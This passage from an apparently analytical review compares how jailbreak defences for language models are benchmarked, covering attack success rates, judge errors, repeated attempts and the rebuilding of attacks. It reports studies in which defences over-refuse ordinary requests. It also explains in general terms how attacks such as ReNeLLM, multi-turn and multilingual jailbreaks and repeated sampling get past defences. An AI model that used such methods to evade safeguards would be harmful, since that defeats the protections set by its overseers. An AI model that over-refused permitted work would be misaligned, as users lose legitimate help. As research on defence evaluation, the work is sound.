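Self-reminder came last on Mistral and almost tied for first on Llama. Xu and colleagues think a reminder can only reinforce safety training the model already has, and that Mistral has less of it. If so, two teams that each tested self-reminder on a different one of these models could honestly report opposite conclusions.

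Hidden State Guard cut the success of 11 of the 13 attacks by at least 96% on both models. It did much worse against ActorBreaker, which unfolds over several messages, and MultiJail, which uses other languages. LlamaGuard was weaker overall but did far better than Hidden State Guard against MultiJail.

Chen and colleagues tested the most defences, 29, against 19 attacks, but only on Vicuna. The average ASR was 51% with no defence. It fell to 13% with RA-LLM, which checks whether a prompt still gets an answer after random parts of it are removed, and to 15% with in-context defence. The weakest defence, Layer-AdvPatcher, left it at 38%. Chen and colleagues describe a "generalization crisis", in which defences fit certain kinds of attack and fail against others. For example, the perplexity filter cut the ASR of GCG, another gibberish attack, from 58% to 3%, but did much less against the Morpheus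 attack. Their discussion gives Morpheus an ASR of 33% with the filter, but their table gives 55%.

Chen and colleagues developed the Morpheus attack themselves but had no such stake in the defences. On the nine commercial models they tested, Morpheus had an average attack success rate of 69%, against 45% for the next best of the 15 attacks. It may really be that much better, since it adapts over several rounds, but new methods usually look better in their own authors' tests.

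Shen and colleagues programmed 12 defences, including one of their own, Jailbreak Antidote, and ran nine of them on their 49 models. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the answer the maximum harmfulness score, so their ASRs are low. Even their most effective attack averaged 24%, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were below 3% with no defence. The defences typically cut a model's ASR by between a third and a half. Two that reword the prompt, paraphrasing and a version of SmoothLLM, did especially well.

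### Where the benchmarks disagree

Several defences appear in more than one benchmark. The next table compares their percentage reductions in ASR. The column for Chen and colleagues shows the reduction in average ASR over all 19 attacks, while the other columns show the average of the reductions for each attack.

| Defence | Luo and Han, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | Chen and colleagues, Vicuna | Xu and colleagues, Mistral | Xu and colleagues, Llama 3 |
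|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 67% | 67% | – | – |
| Prompt Guard | 54% | 57% | – | – |
| Llama Guard | 67% | – | 69% | 58% |
| Aligner | – | 65% | 45% | 39% |
| Perplexity filter | 19% | 46% | – | – |
| Self-reminder | 18% | 54% | 31% | 91% |
| RPO | 2% | 48% | – | – |
| In-context defence | 12% | 71% | – | – |

The benchmarks agree well about the first three defences, which are all separate models trained to recognise harmful or malicious text. They agree even though they used different attacks, requests and judges, and in some cases different versions of the filter. They disagree widely about the defences that add text to the prompt. In-context defence came second of 29 in Chen and colleagues' test but was one of the weakest in Luo and Han's. The benchmarks also disagree about paraphrasing, which was among the best defences in Shen and colleagues' test but about 20th of 29 in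 Chen and colleagues'.

The benchmarks use different sets of attacks, which explains some of this, as it does for the perplexity filter. It can't explain all of it, because the first two benchmarks both include ReNeLLM attacks on a 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. The table gives ReNeLLM's success rates. Luo and Han's figures are for one run of up to 20 attempts per goal, instead of their full budget of 80.

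| Defence | ReNeLLM's ASR in Chen and colleagues | ReNeLLM's ASR in Luo and Han |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 60% |
| GuardReasoner | 7% | 14% |
| Perplexity filter | 34% | 64% |
| Self-reminder | 8% | 60% |
| RPO | 10% | 62% |
| In-context defence | 5% | 63% |

Chen and colleagues found that the last three defences stopped most of these attacks, but Luo and Han found that they stopped none. The larger number of attempts is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. The attack succeeded on only 60% of goals with no defence, so that rate would probably have fallen if the defences had weakened the attack much.

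Several other differences remain. Luo and Han used 100 requests and one judge, while Chen and colleagues used 342 requests and averaged the verdicts of 19 judges for their undefended rates. Judges often disagree about the same answer. The two teams may also have set up the attack or the defences differently. For instance, Luo and Han gave in-context defence ten examples of refusals, whereas its developers had used one or two. More examples should strengthen the defence, which makes its poor result harder to explain.

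The published results don't show which of these differences matters most. Someone choosing a defence can therefore have some confidence in a benchmark's results for the trained filters, but should have much less in those for added text, even though the same neutral team produced both.

### Circuit Breakers beside its introducing paper

The paper that introduced Circuit Breakers and a later benchmark both tested it on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which makes the comparison between them unusually close.

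| Test | Attacks | Reduction on Mistral | Reduction on Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing paper (2024) | A varied set, some needing full access to the model, none over several messages | 87% | 90% |
| Xu and colleagues | 13, including one over several messages | 71% | 77% |
| Xu and colleagues, without that attack | 12 | 72% | 81% |

The defence did worse in the later test but still stopped most attacks. Of the attacks that would have succeeded without it, the share that got through rose from 13% to 29% on Mistral and from 10% to 23% on Llama 3. Leaving out the attack that unfolds over several messages narrows the gap only slightly. The method of averaging also matters a little. In Xu and colleagues' results, the defence reduces the average attack success rate by about 73% on Mistral and 70% on Llama 3.

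The averages again combine very uneven results. Circuit Breakers achieved a reduction of 97% on Llama 3 but only 23% on Mistral against an attack called DrAttack. Against CodeAttacker, the reduction was 29% on Llama 3 and 80% on Mistral. A different selection from the same 13 attacks could have put the later result above the original one or far below it.

This drop is much smaller than those in the adaptive tests, some of which broke the same defence completely. It could have occurred because the authors' test design somewhat favoured their defence, or because the later suite was harder. Xu and colleagues did not run a rival defence on the original suite, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

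One defence says little about defences in general. No tally like that of Buchka and colleagues appears to exist for jailbreak defences.

### Filters and unfamiliar attacks

Trained filters look like the most dependable defences in these benchmarks, but a filter may do well because it was trained on similar text, a problem that defences without training data do not have. The usual check is to train the filter on several data sets and test it on one that was left out, repeating this until each has been left out once. Luo and Han, Xu and Chen and their colleagues instead compare finished filters, some of which may have been trained on public jailbreaks or on the same lists of requests, so even a neutral team could get a result that is too good.

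Luo and Han's results suggest that unfamiliar attack prompts matter more than unfamiliar goals. When they moved to the HarmBench goals, most of which were new, the two filters in the low-memory combination did about as well as before. But their success varied enormously with the attack. Prompt Guard 2 blocked every attempt by Adaptive and Refusal and about half of the SeqBreak attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but it made no difference against ReNeLLM. Adaptive and Refusal use fixed, published templates that a filter could learn to recognise, whereas ReNeLLM writes new prompts.

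This fits the idea that the filter recognises the style of an attack more than the request inside it, though ReNeLLM's prompts might be hard to detect even for a filter trained on them. If the idea is right, a team that tests its filter on new requests in familiar templates will see almost no drop in performance and learn little about how the filter would handle a new kind of attack. A more informative test would keep a whole family of attacks out of training and use it only in the final evaluation.

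## Changing the measure: attempts, judges and ordinary use

The benchmarks that disagreed about added-text defences also differed in the number of attempts per goal and in their judges. Choices like these can change a defence's score even when the defence, the model and the attacks stay the same.

### How the number of attempts changes the score

As CAISI's tests showed, an attack that fails once may succeed when the attacker repeats it. Suppose that each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All K attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^K, which gives:

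chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

The table applies this to an invented defence that cuts p from 5% to 1% on every goal.

| Attempts per goal | ASR without the defence | ASR with the defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 76% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 36% |
| 392 | 100% | 98% | 2% |

The defence behaves identically in every row. An attacker needs an average of 20 attempts for one success without it, and 100 with it. The extra attempts may be a serious obstacle for an attacker whose account will be closed after a few blocked requests, but not for one who can run the system at home. A team that allows one attempt per goal could truthfully report that the defence reduces the attack success rate by 80%, while another that allows 392 could report a reduction of 2%.

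The number of attempts can also change which of two defences looks better. Suppose one defence leaves each attempt a 1% chance of success on every goal, and another blocks every attempt on 99 goals out of 100 but always fails on the last one. Both have an ASR of 1% with one attempt per goal. With 100 attempts per goal, the first defence's ASR rises to 63% and the second's stays at 1%.

Real attacks differ in how much they gain from repetition. Xu and colleagues picked 12 harmful questions and used each attack to generate ten prompts per question. The attack called Adaptive had the same outcome all ten times on 11 of the 12 questions, so more attempts would rarely have helped it. ReNeLLM, another attack, succeeded with some prompts and failed with others on every question. A test with one attempt per question would therefore understate the threat from ReNeLLM much more than from Adaptive.

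### When one side gets more attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two attacks with very different budgets. An earlier team had introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that collects many answers under different generation settings. The team reported that it had an ASR of 0.89 on a Llama 2 model, compared with 0.31 for GCG, the gibberish attack.

For GCG, the team spent 500 steps optimising a string of gibberish for each request and then collected one answer. For its own attack, it collected eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and had a scoring model pick the most promising one. Even if each answer has only a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. They suggest that a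 fairer test would have given GCG credit if any of 392 strings from its search had worked.

They then reran the experiment with 49 answers per request under every setting. On the same model, the ASR for a single answer stayed at about 0.2 under most settings, while the ASR for the best of 49 answers rose as the settings made the answers more varied. More variety made some requests less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but left fewer requests with almost no chance of success. The extra attempts therefore explained much of the attack's apparent strength, although on a smaller model the single-answer ASR also rose somewhat.

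Simply repeating a request can be a strong attack. Another team compared 17 jailbreaks, giving each about 50 attempts per request, but tried the unmodified requests only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 attempts on one of the same models, the ASR was 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 0.88 on that model, and many of the others had scored below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The rerun also used a setting that makes a model's answers unusually erratic.

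Some of the 160 requests in that comparison were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the developer's rules. They found one whose answer would clearly break the rules, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly allowed. A defence tested on such a list could improve its score by refusing requests it should answer.

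None of these experiments included an added defence, so they don't show how often papers that introduce defences give attackers unequal numbers of attempts. But the same formula applies to defences, so a team that allowed 10 attempts against its own defence and 100 against a rival's would get a similarly misleading result.

### Several success rates from one set of results

The number of attempts is only one of the choices that affect an ASR. Besides the average or highest ASR of its three attacks, the imaginary team described at the start could have reported the share of goals that at least one attack achieved. The attacks succeeded on 1, 2 and 9 of the 100 goals, so this ASR would be between 9% and 12%, depending on how many goals were achieved by more than one attack.

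Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use "Top-1" both for the score of the single best attack and for a score that lets the attacker use a different attack on each goal. Many papers define their attack success rate ambiguously, and their published code often leaves out the calculation, so readers may be unable to tell whether two figures measure the same thing.

The ASR also depends on which goals the attacker practised on. Someone who tries 50 prompt templates on 100 goals and reports the best template's score on those same goals will probably overstate how well it works on new ones, and so make the defence look weaker than it is. Jelizarow and colleagues showed the same problem with classifiers tuned and tested on the same patients.

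### How a judge's mistakes enter the score

Let α be the true success rate, the one a perfect judge would report. A real judge recognises only some of the real successes, and that share is its true positive rate (TPR). It also wrongly counts some failures as successes, and that share is its false positive rate (FPR). Since real successes make up α of the answers and failures make up the remaining 1 − α:

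expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable systems and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. Their figures imply the error rates in the table.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes that the judge counts (TPR) | 90% | 76% |
| Failures that the judge wrongly counts (FPR) | 30% | 16% |
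| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 60% | 46% |

System B looks 14 points safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

Researchers who know both error rates can undo the distortion by rearranging the formula:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, the true rate. But people would need to label a sample of each system's answers, because the judge's error rates may differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues write that jailbreak studies rarely assess their judges separately for each model.

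False positives matter most when a defence is good, because nearly all attacks then fail. Suppose that a judge recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes. If a defence cuts the true success rate from 60% to 1%, a 98% reduction, the reported ASR falls from 56% to 5.9%, a 90% reduction. A second defence with a true rate of 3% would have a reported ASR of 7.6%, only slightly worse than the first, although it lets through three times as many attacks.

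Repeated attempts inflate the effect of a judge's errors, since a goal usually counts as lost after one apparent success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate what happens if a judge mistakes 1% of failed attempts for successes and the attacker gets 50 attempts per goal. If the errors are independent, the judge will report success on 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%, of the goals even if every attempt failed.

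That calculation suggests that some defences have an advantage. If a filter always returns the same stock refusal, the judge has no new text to misclassify on repeated attempts. A defence that retrains the model may produce a differently worded refusal each time, which would give the judge 50 chances to make a mistake. Two equally secure defences could therefore get very different scores. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since Nguyen and colleagues did not test any defences.

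### How accurate judges are

Published estimates of judges' accuracy vary widely. Xu and colleagues compared several automated judges with human labels. The best judge, a system of several cooperating models, came within 0.34 percentage points of the overall ASR based on human labels, while LlamaGuard was off by about 8 points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports judges that did little better than chance.

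*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) covers five attacks on four models. The researchers had people label 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of these answers. The flagged answers excluded most clear refusals, which are easy to judge, so the judges' poor results apply to difficult cases. A judge could do badly on these and still be right about most answers in an ordinary test. But when a defence has a very low ASR, a few difficult cases may determine that rate.

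Xu and colleagues' comparison of overall ASRs is also lenient because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. In the example above, the judge is wrong about a fifth of system B's answers, but the system's ASR is only 4 points too low.

The same judge can also be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, HarmBench's judge correctly classified about 45% of the selected answers when Llama 3.1 8B responded to plain requests, and about 58% when a larger Gemma model did. One attack in the study samples up to 10,000 answers per request, which gives a judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported ASR, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for answers the judge had wrongly counted.

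### Defences that change what the judge reads

These studies did not measure how a judge's errors change when someone adds a defence. But defences can change the length, coherence and style of a model's answers, and there is some evidence that each of these affects judges.

HarmBench found that reported ASRs fell as models wrote longer answers. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that adding words to the end of a harmful answer would rarely make it harmless, so the judge's error rate may depend on length. If so, a defence could get a better score by lengthening answers, or a worse one by shortening them, without any change in safety. Shorter answers may also leave out harmful detail, so a test would have to separate the two effects.

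A judge that looks only for refusal phrases would count the nonsense that Circuit Breakers produces as a successful attack, which would make the defence look worse than it is. Similarly, the team that introduced the Generation Exploitation attack found that its judge flagged some answers containing only technical markers, and had to filter them out. A judge might also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a whole answer as nonsense even though it gave away something harmful before breaking down. *A Coin Flip for Safety* names Circuit Breakers as a defence that may make judging harder, but does not test it.

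An answer's style may also affect how judges rate it. The same paper cites earlier work in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A defence that made a model apologise and then comply could therefore look safer than it was.

### From first place to last

Nguyen and colleagues show how much a judge can change a result in practice. They ran eight attacks on three small models, using 50 harmful requests, and scored the answers in three ways:

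- Keyword matching counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success.
- A trained classifier gives each answer a risk score.
- A language model, Qwen3-30B, follows a written rubric that asks whether the answer refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

The table shows ASRs for all three models combined. The language attack translates requests into languages rare in training data, PAP uses persuasion, and DeepInception uses a fictional scenario.

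| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language attack | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The language attack ranked first under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 answers from one model that their scoring procedure had selected for this attack. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping.

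The classifier scored the language attack much higher than the rubric did and DeepInception much lower, so neither judge was consistently stricter. Nguyen and colleagues caution that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, because judges may define success differently.

Such a choice could plausibly determine whether a defence appears to work. A defence against the language attack would start from an ASR of 96% under keyword matching but 2.7% under the rubric. With keyword matching, its developers could claim a huge improvement by turning useless translations into refusals, while the rubric would leave the defence almost nothing to prevent.

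Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. On the model Vicuna, DeepInception scored 32% with one answer per request, while an attack that rewrites the request scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. With five answers per request for DeepInception and one search of up to five rounds for the rewriting attack, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%.

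The change affected both the number of answers and the number of starting points for the rewriting attack, so the experiment cannot show how much each mattered. The limits were still not fully equal, because the rewriting attack also uses the model to revise and check its prompts.

DeepInception's rise also shows that the simple formula can overestimate ASR over repeated attempts. If every request had a 32% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would have produced an ASR of about 85%. The actual figure was 66%, probably because the attack worked easily on some requests and hardly ever on others.

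Nguyen and colleagues also asked Llama 2 each of the 50 unmodified requests 100 times, at a common default setting. With a single answer per request, the ASR had been zero under all three judges. With 100 answers, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that included words from the request. One researcher read the answers informally and put the true figure at about 42%, so repetition had exposed real failures as well as mistakes by the judges.

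These figures all come from small models and a short list of requests. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment, claim statistical significance or validate the rubric judge independently. Some attacks also used the same Qwen model to write or select prompts. The exact percentages may not carry over to other systems, but a gap of 93 points between two judges is too large to dismiss as noise.

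### What a defence costs ordinary users

A defence can also lower its ASR by refusing harmless requests or giving worse answers to them. Xu and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and found that 20 evaluated attacks by success rate alone. Measuring ordinary use as well is a clear improvement, but the result depends heavily on which test researchers choose.

In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of 11 defences on six small, fairly old models. The table shows some of their results for Mistral 7B. Self-Defend prompts a model to examine the user's intention before answering. The harmful requests had no jailbreak added.

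| Result on Mistral 7B | No defence | Self-Defend | Perplexity filter | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests not refused | 28.0% | 1.0% | 27.5% | 25.5% |
| Ordinary requests fully refused | 2.0% | 67.7% | 43.3% | 2.0% |
| Harmless XSTest requests fully refused | 0.4% | 80.8% | 11.6% | 0.8% |
| School maths problems solved | 55% | 1% | 55% | 55% |
| Health questions answered correctly | 42% | 10% | 42% | 14% |
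| Law questions answered correctly | 24% | 23% | 24% | 9% |

A paper that reported only the first row would make Self-Defend look excellent, although the defence made the model almost useless. Each of these defences also has at least one test of ordinary use on which it seems to do almost no harm. A team could report only Self-Defend's results on law questions, the perplexity filter's on any of the three subjects, or LlamaGuard's on maths and refusals, and each result would be accurate.

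How hard an over-refusal test is can depend on the kind of defence. XSTest's harmless requests use risky-sounding wording, which is supposed to make the test demanding. Self-Defend on a Gemma model fully refused 53.2% of them, compared with 14.6% of ordinary requests. But the perplexity filter did worse on ordinary requests than on XSTest on all six models, refusing about 43% to 45% of the ordinary ones. The filter responds to improbable text, so dangerous-sounding words don't necessarily trigger it.

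Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say that simple rules such as the perplexity filter are often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, because they preserve accuracy and add little overhead. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with the filter refusing more than two in five ordinary requests. With a different threshold, the filter might refuse far fewer, but it might also stop fewer attacks, and the team would have to measure both again.

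LlamaGuard's effect on accuracy can vary widely by subject. On a Llama model, it left accuracy on school maths at 81% but cut accuracy on health questions from 53% to 15%. With LlamaGuard, health accuracy was 14% or 15% on all three models for which Zhang and colleagues report these scores. The filter may have blocked questions because they were about health, although the experiment doesn't establish the cause. Xu and colleagues found little or no loss from LlamaGuard, but most of their tasks involved maths or logic, which a safety filter is unlikely to block.

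A defence that retrains the model can show an equally large gap. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average ASR of 1.3% for LAT, a rival to the defence it introduces. With LAT, the model complied with 86.8% of prompts from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, but with only 10.0% of XSTest prompts. A reader who saw only the Alpaca figure would think LAT had a modest effect on ordinary use. Because these results come from a competitor's paper, LAT's developers might have found settings that better balanced safety and compliance.

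Results on ordinary prompts still matter, because most users aren't attacking anything. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a filter stops every attack but also refuses 2% of harmless requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 100 attacks and 1,998 harmless requests, or about 20 harmless requests for every attack. A small difference in over-refusal may therefore matter more to an operator than a small difference in ASR.

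Defences can also make a system slower and more expensive. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM, which answers each prompt repeatedly, raised delay and energy use by more than 400% on one model. They also found that the papers introducing several well-known defences, including SmoothLLM and LlamaGuard, typically covered only some of these effects.

Recent papers that introduce defences measure more, though not always the same things. *TERM* (2026) reports results on seven attacks, two tests of over-refusal and a test of general answer quality. It uses the same prompts and generation limits for the defended and undefended models. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) checks how often its detector flags ordinary instructions as jailbreaks. This check is useful, but ordinary instructions may be an easy test for a detector that reacts to sensitive topics.

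*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that its defence needs about three times as many model calls and takes 43% longer. It also claims that the defence does not reduce usability, because scores on two sets of exam-style questions stayed within about two points of the undefended model's. One of those sets was GSM8K, the same school maths problems on which the perplexity filter did not lower the score, even though it refused more than 40% of ordinary requests. A GSM8K score therefore can't establish that the new defence preserves usability, though it may well be much more usable than that filter.

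## Who re-evaluates, and whether the method is rebuilt faithfully

People can retest a defence with sensible attacks, models and measures and still get a misleading result. They may want the defence to fail, or they may have set up the attack or the defence incorrectly. Defence authors have complained about retests of their work, and at least one of them found a serious mistake in a retest.

### What the testers stand to gain

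Researchers who propose a new attack look more successful if well-known defences fail against it. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* reported a 100% success rate using a kind of attack that Leo Schwinn, one of its two authors, had worked on before. Researchers who propose a new defence have a similar reason to want older ones to look weak. Benchmark builders such as Luo and Han, who entered no defence of their own, have less to gain from any particular result.

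Boulesteix and colleagues count a comparison as neutral only if it is the main purpose of the article, so only the benchmark builders would meet their definition. Under the looser rule of Buchka and colleagues, a paper on a new attack might still be neutral about which of two existing defences is better, since its authors would want to break both, but not about whether either defence works.

Researchers can get badly wrong results when they test a rival's method. The paper that introduced Sabre, a defence for image classifiers, compared it with adversarial training on pictures of handwritten digits and reported that attacks on the older method succeeded more than 70% of the time. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, objected that the correct figure was about 11%, so Sabre's improvement looked much larger than it was. Sabre's developers replied that they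 had used a public version of adversarial training, which trained against a 7-step attack, while the usual result came from training against a 40-step attack. That may well have been an innocent choice, but it weakened the method Sabre was compared with.

Some benchmark builders also have something to promote. Shen and colleagues included their own defence in their benchmark, and Chen and colleagues included their own attack in theirs. Scale Labs compared how well human attackers and automated attacks did against published defences. It also released a collection of tactics from dozens of commercial red-teaming engagements, in which clients pay for simulated attacks. The company had no defence in the comparison, but it benefits if people believe that human testers find weaknesses that automated attacks miss.

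Interests can also conflict within one team. The 12-defence study by Nasr and colleagues has co-authors who work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build models and safeguards themselves. One of the 12 defences was Prompt Sandwiching, for which the study cites a work by Sander Schulhoff, one of the study's main contributors. Buchka and colleagues concede that they could not verify neutrality even in their own field, because they knew nothing about the authors' personal feelings and connections.

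Public institutes have no defence to sell, though one that relies on a developer's cooperation might still have a reason to test gently. The 81% success rate that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute achieved against the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives little sign that they did.

A developer's own researchers can test its products as hard as outsiders do, as Google's did with Gemini 4 Argon. Independent evaluators therefore won't necessarily run a harder test, though they have one less reason to run an easy one.

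### Does it matter who found the attack?

A good objection to worrying about testers' motives is that a prompt that gets past a filter shows a weakness in the filter, regardless of who wrote it or why. Other people can run the prompt to check. A tester who badly wants to break a defence may even be more useful than an indifferent one, because they will keep trying.

The objection holds only if the attack stayed within the threat model, the tester attacked the real defence, and the attack succeeded. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure they weren't exploiting flaws in the scoring. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) corrects an earlier version of the report, in which the attack broke the threat model. The defence classifies an image by combining predictions from several noisy copies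 at different resolutions, and its developers claimed it resists pixel changes up to a fixed size. The attack ran in stages, and the code measured each change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could grow with every stage and ended up ten times larger than the limit.

Stanislav Fort, who had helped introduce the defence, found the bug. After correcting it, the team still cut the defence's accuracy from 62% to 11% on one set of images and from 48% to 14% on another. The corrected report also includes results from three researchers who had evaluated the defence separately. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a second program that does nothing else.

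The defence turned out to be weak, but readers of the first version had no sound evidence of that. An attacker's motives therefore matter less if others can check the attack, and Fort had an obvious motive to check this one.

A working attack also proves only that a weakness exists, not that the attack would succeed at the same rate on other goals or that the defence is worse than its rivals. Those claims depend on how the tester chose the goals, set the query budget and configured each defence, so the tester's interests can affect them just as a defence author's can.

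### Which defences get retested

Retesters rarely choose defences at random. Nasr and colleagues chose theirs to cover a wide range of techniques. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) chose two defences whose authors had clearly defined the threat model and said when the defence would fail. That is a sensible way to choose, but a team can then make its defence more likely to be retested by stating its claims precisely.

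Some defences are also retested because their results look too good. Circuit Breakers reported high robustness to an attack with no limit on its size, although such attacks had always been expected to succeed in other areas of machine learning. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* gives this as a reason to doubt the result. Defences retested for this reason will probably fail more often than average, so the failure rate among retested defences may be too high to apply to the rest.

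Access to code may have the opposite effect. The Circuit Breakers team published its code and models and helped with the retest, which made it considerably less work. Fort's paper reported slightly better results for larger models, but these had not been released, so Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues could not test them. If careful teams are more likely to share their code and models, the defences that nobody can check may be worse than the ones that people have broken.

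A few people also do much of the retesting. Nicholas Carlini is an author of the studies led by Athalye, Tramèr, Nasr, Qi and Zhang, and of the one on Sabre, so these studies are less independent of one another than their number suggests. The interests of a small group also partly determine which defences are retested.

Nobody knows how many attempts to break a defence fail without being reported. Attackers are probably hardly more willing to publish failures than researchers who propose new methods. One successful attack is enough to show that a defence can be broken, but unreported failures make it much harder to tell how often defences fail, or which ones have survived a serious attempt.

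Athalye and colleagues reported that they could not reduce the claimed accuracy of adversarial training, which is useful evidence in its favour. Boulesteix and colleagues think publishing every negative result would be impossible, and suggest including the important ones in large comparisons. A team attacking defences could do this by choosing its targets in advance and reporting on all of them, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

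### Rebuilding an attack from its paper

Retesters using someone else's attack often have to write their own version of it. If their version is weaker than the original, every defence they test with it will look better than it should. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how large these errors can be. They built a system of AI agents that reads a paper on a jailbreak and writes a working version of the attack. One agent plans the work, another writes the code and a third checks it against the plan.

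The system rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 with the help of the original code and eight from the paper alone. Fang and colleagues ran each attack on the target model and requests used in its paper, with the same judge where they could. On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones.

That average is close to zero mainly because large differences in opposite directions cancel out. The individual differences ranged from −16 to +20 points, and their average size, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points. Some of this variation must be chance, but a gap of five or six points between two rebuilt attacks may not exist between the originals.

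The average also benefited from a repair step that worked in only one direction. If a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short of its published success rate, another AI agent looked for the cause and tried to fix it. The system kept the new version only if it scored at least as well as the old one. This step ran on six attacks and reduced their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Spread over all 30 attacks, the gain is:

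6 × (16.2 − 7.6) / 30 ≈ 1.7 percentage points

Without the repairs, the average difference would therefore have been about −1.5 points instead of +0.26. Four attacks came out more than 10 points too strong, and the system had no similar step to correct them. The one that was 20 points too strong retried more persistently than the original, so it was arguably an improved attack rather than a faithful copy.

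There is a reasonable case for the repair step, because an attack that is too weak can hide a defence's failings. But the low average reflects the decision to fix only weak copies, so it is a poorer measure of how accurately the system rebuilds attacks.

The results also differ by whether the original code was available. Going by Fang and colleagues' individual figures, the eight attacks rebuilt from text alone averaged about 4.5 points below their published success rates, while the 22 rebuilt with code averaged about 2 points above. The two groups contain different attacks, so code may not be the only reason for the gap.

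A more direct test rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the papers alone and once with the code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The code added only about 5 points for the two simplest attacks but 48.6 points for GTA, a complicated attack that unfolds over several messages. The five included the attacks with the largest gains in the main experiment, so the typical benefit of having the code is probably smaller. Still, a benchmark built from the papers alone would tend to have weak versions of the most elaborate attacks, which would make any defence tested against them look better than it is.

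The result also depends on who rebuilds the method. When Fang and colleagues replaced the AI model that planned the work with another one, GTA's success rate fell from 100% to 46%, though both models had the same paper and code. The success rate was 94% with no planning stage, so using the second model's plan was much worse than using no plan.

Matching the published success rate doesn't prove that a rebuilt attack is faithful, because two different attacks can succeed equally often. Fang and colleagues therefore compared some of the rebuilt attacks with the originals step by step. In one check on three requests, both versions succeeded on the same two and failed on the third after using all 20 attempts. This is reassuring about that attack, but three requests is a very small sample.

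Mistakes can also spread through software that many researchers share. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes bugs in widely used tools for attacking language models. One bug affects attacks such as GCG, which search over tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. Some token sequences can't be produced by typing any text, so an attack that uses them wouldn't work against a real chatbot. The usual check for such sequences missed some in 94% of test runs.

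*AdversariaLLM* fixed this and other errors in how the tools prepared text. On some models, the corrected attack's success rate was up to 28% higher, with the model, requests and attack method unchanged. A team that tested its defence with the faulty tools could have reported its results honestly and still overstated the protection.

Neither project shows how faithfully people rebuild defences. Fang and colleagues leave that to future work, and *AdversariaLLM* doesn't yet directly support defences added around a model, such as SmoothLLM. A badly rebuilt defence would usually look too weak rather than too strong. Even neutral testers run this risk because they have to choose settings, as Luo and Han did for in-context defence.

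### Disputes over code, settings and versions

Retesters can avoid rebuilding a defence if its authors share their code and trained model, but they then risk repeating any mistakes in the original test. Qi and colleagues ran into this problem with RepNoise and TAR, two defences meant to stop attackers from restoring harmful abilities by retraining open-weight models, which anyone can download.

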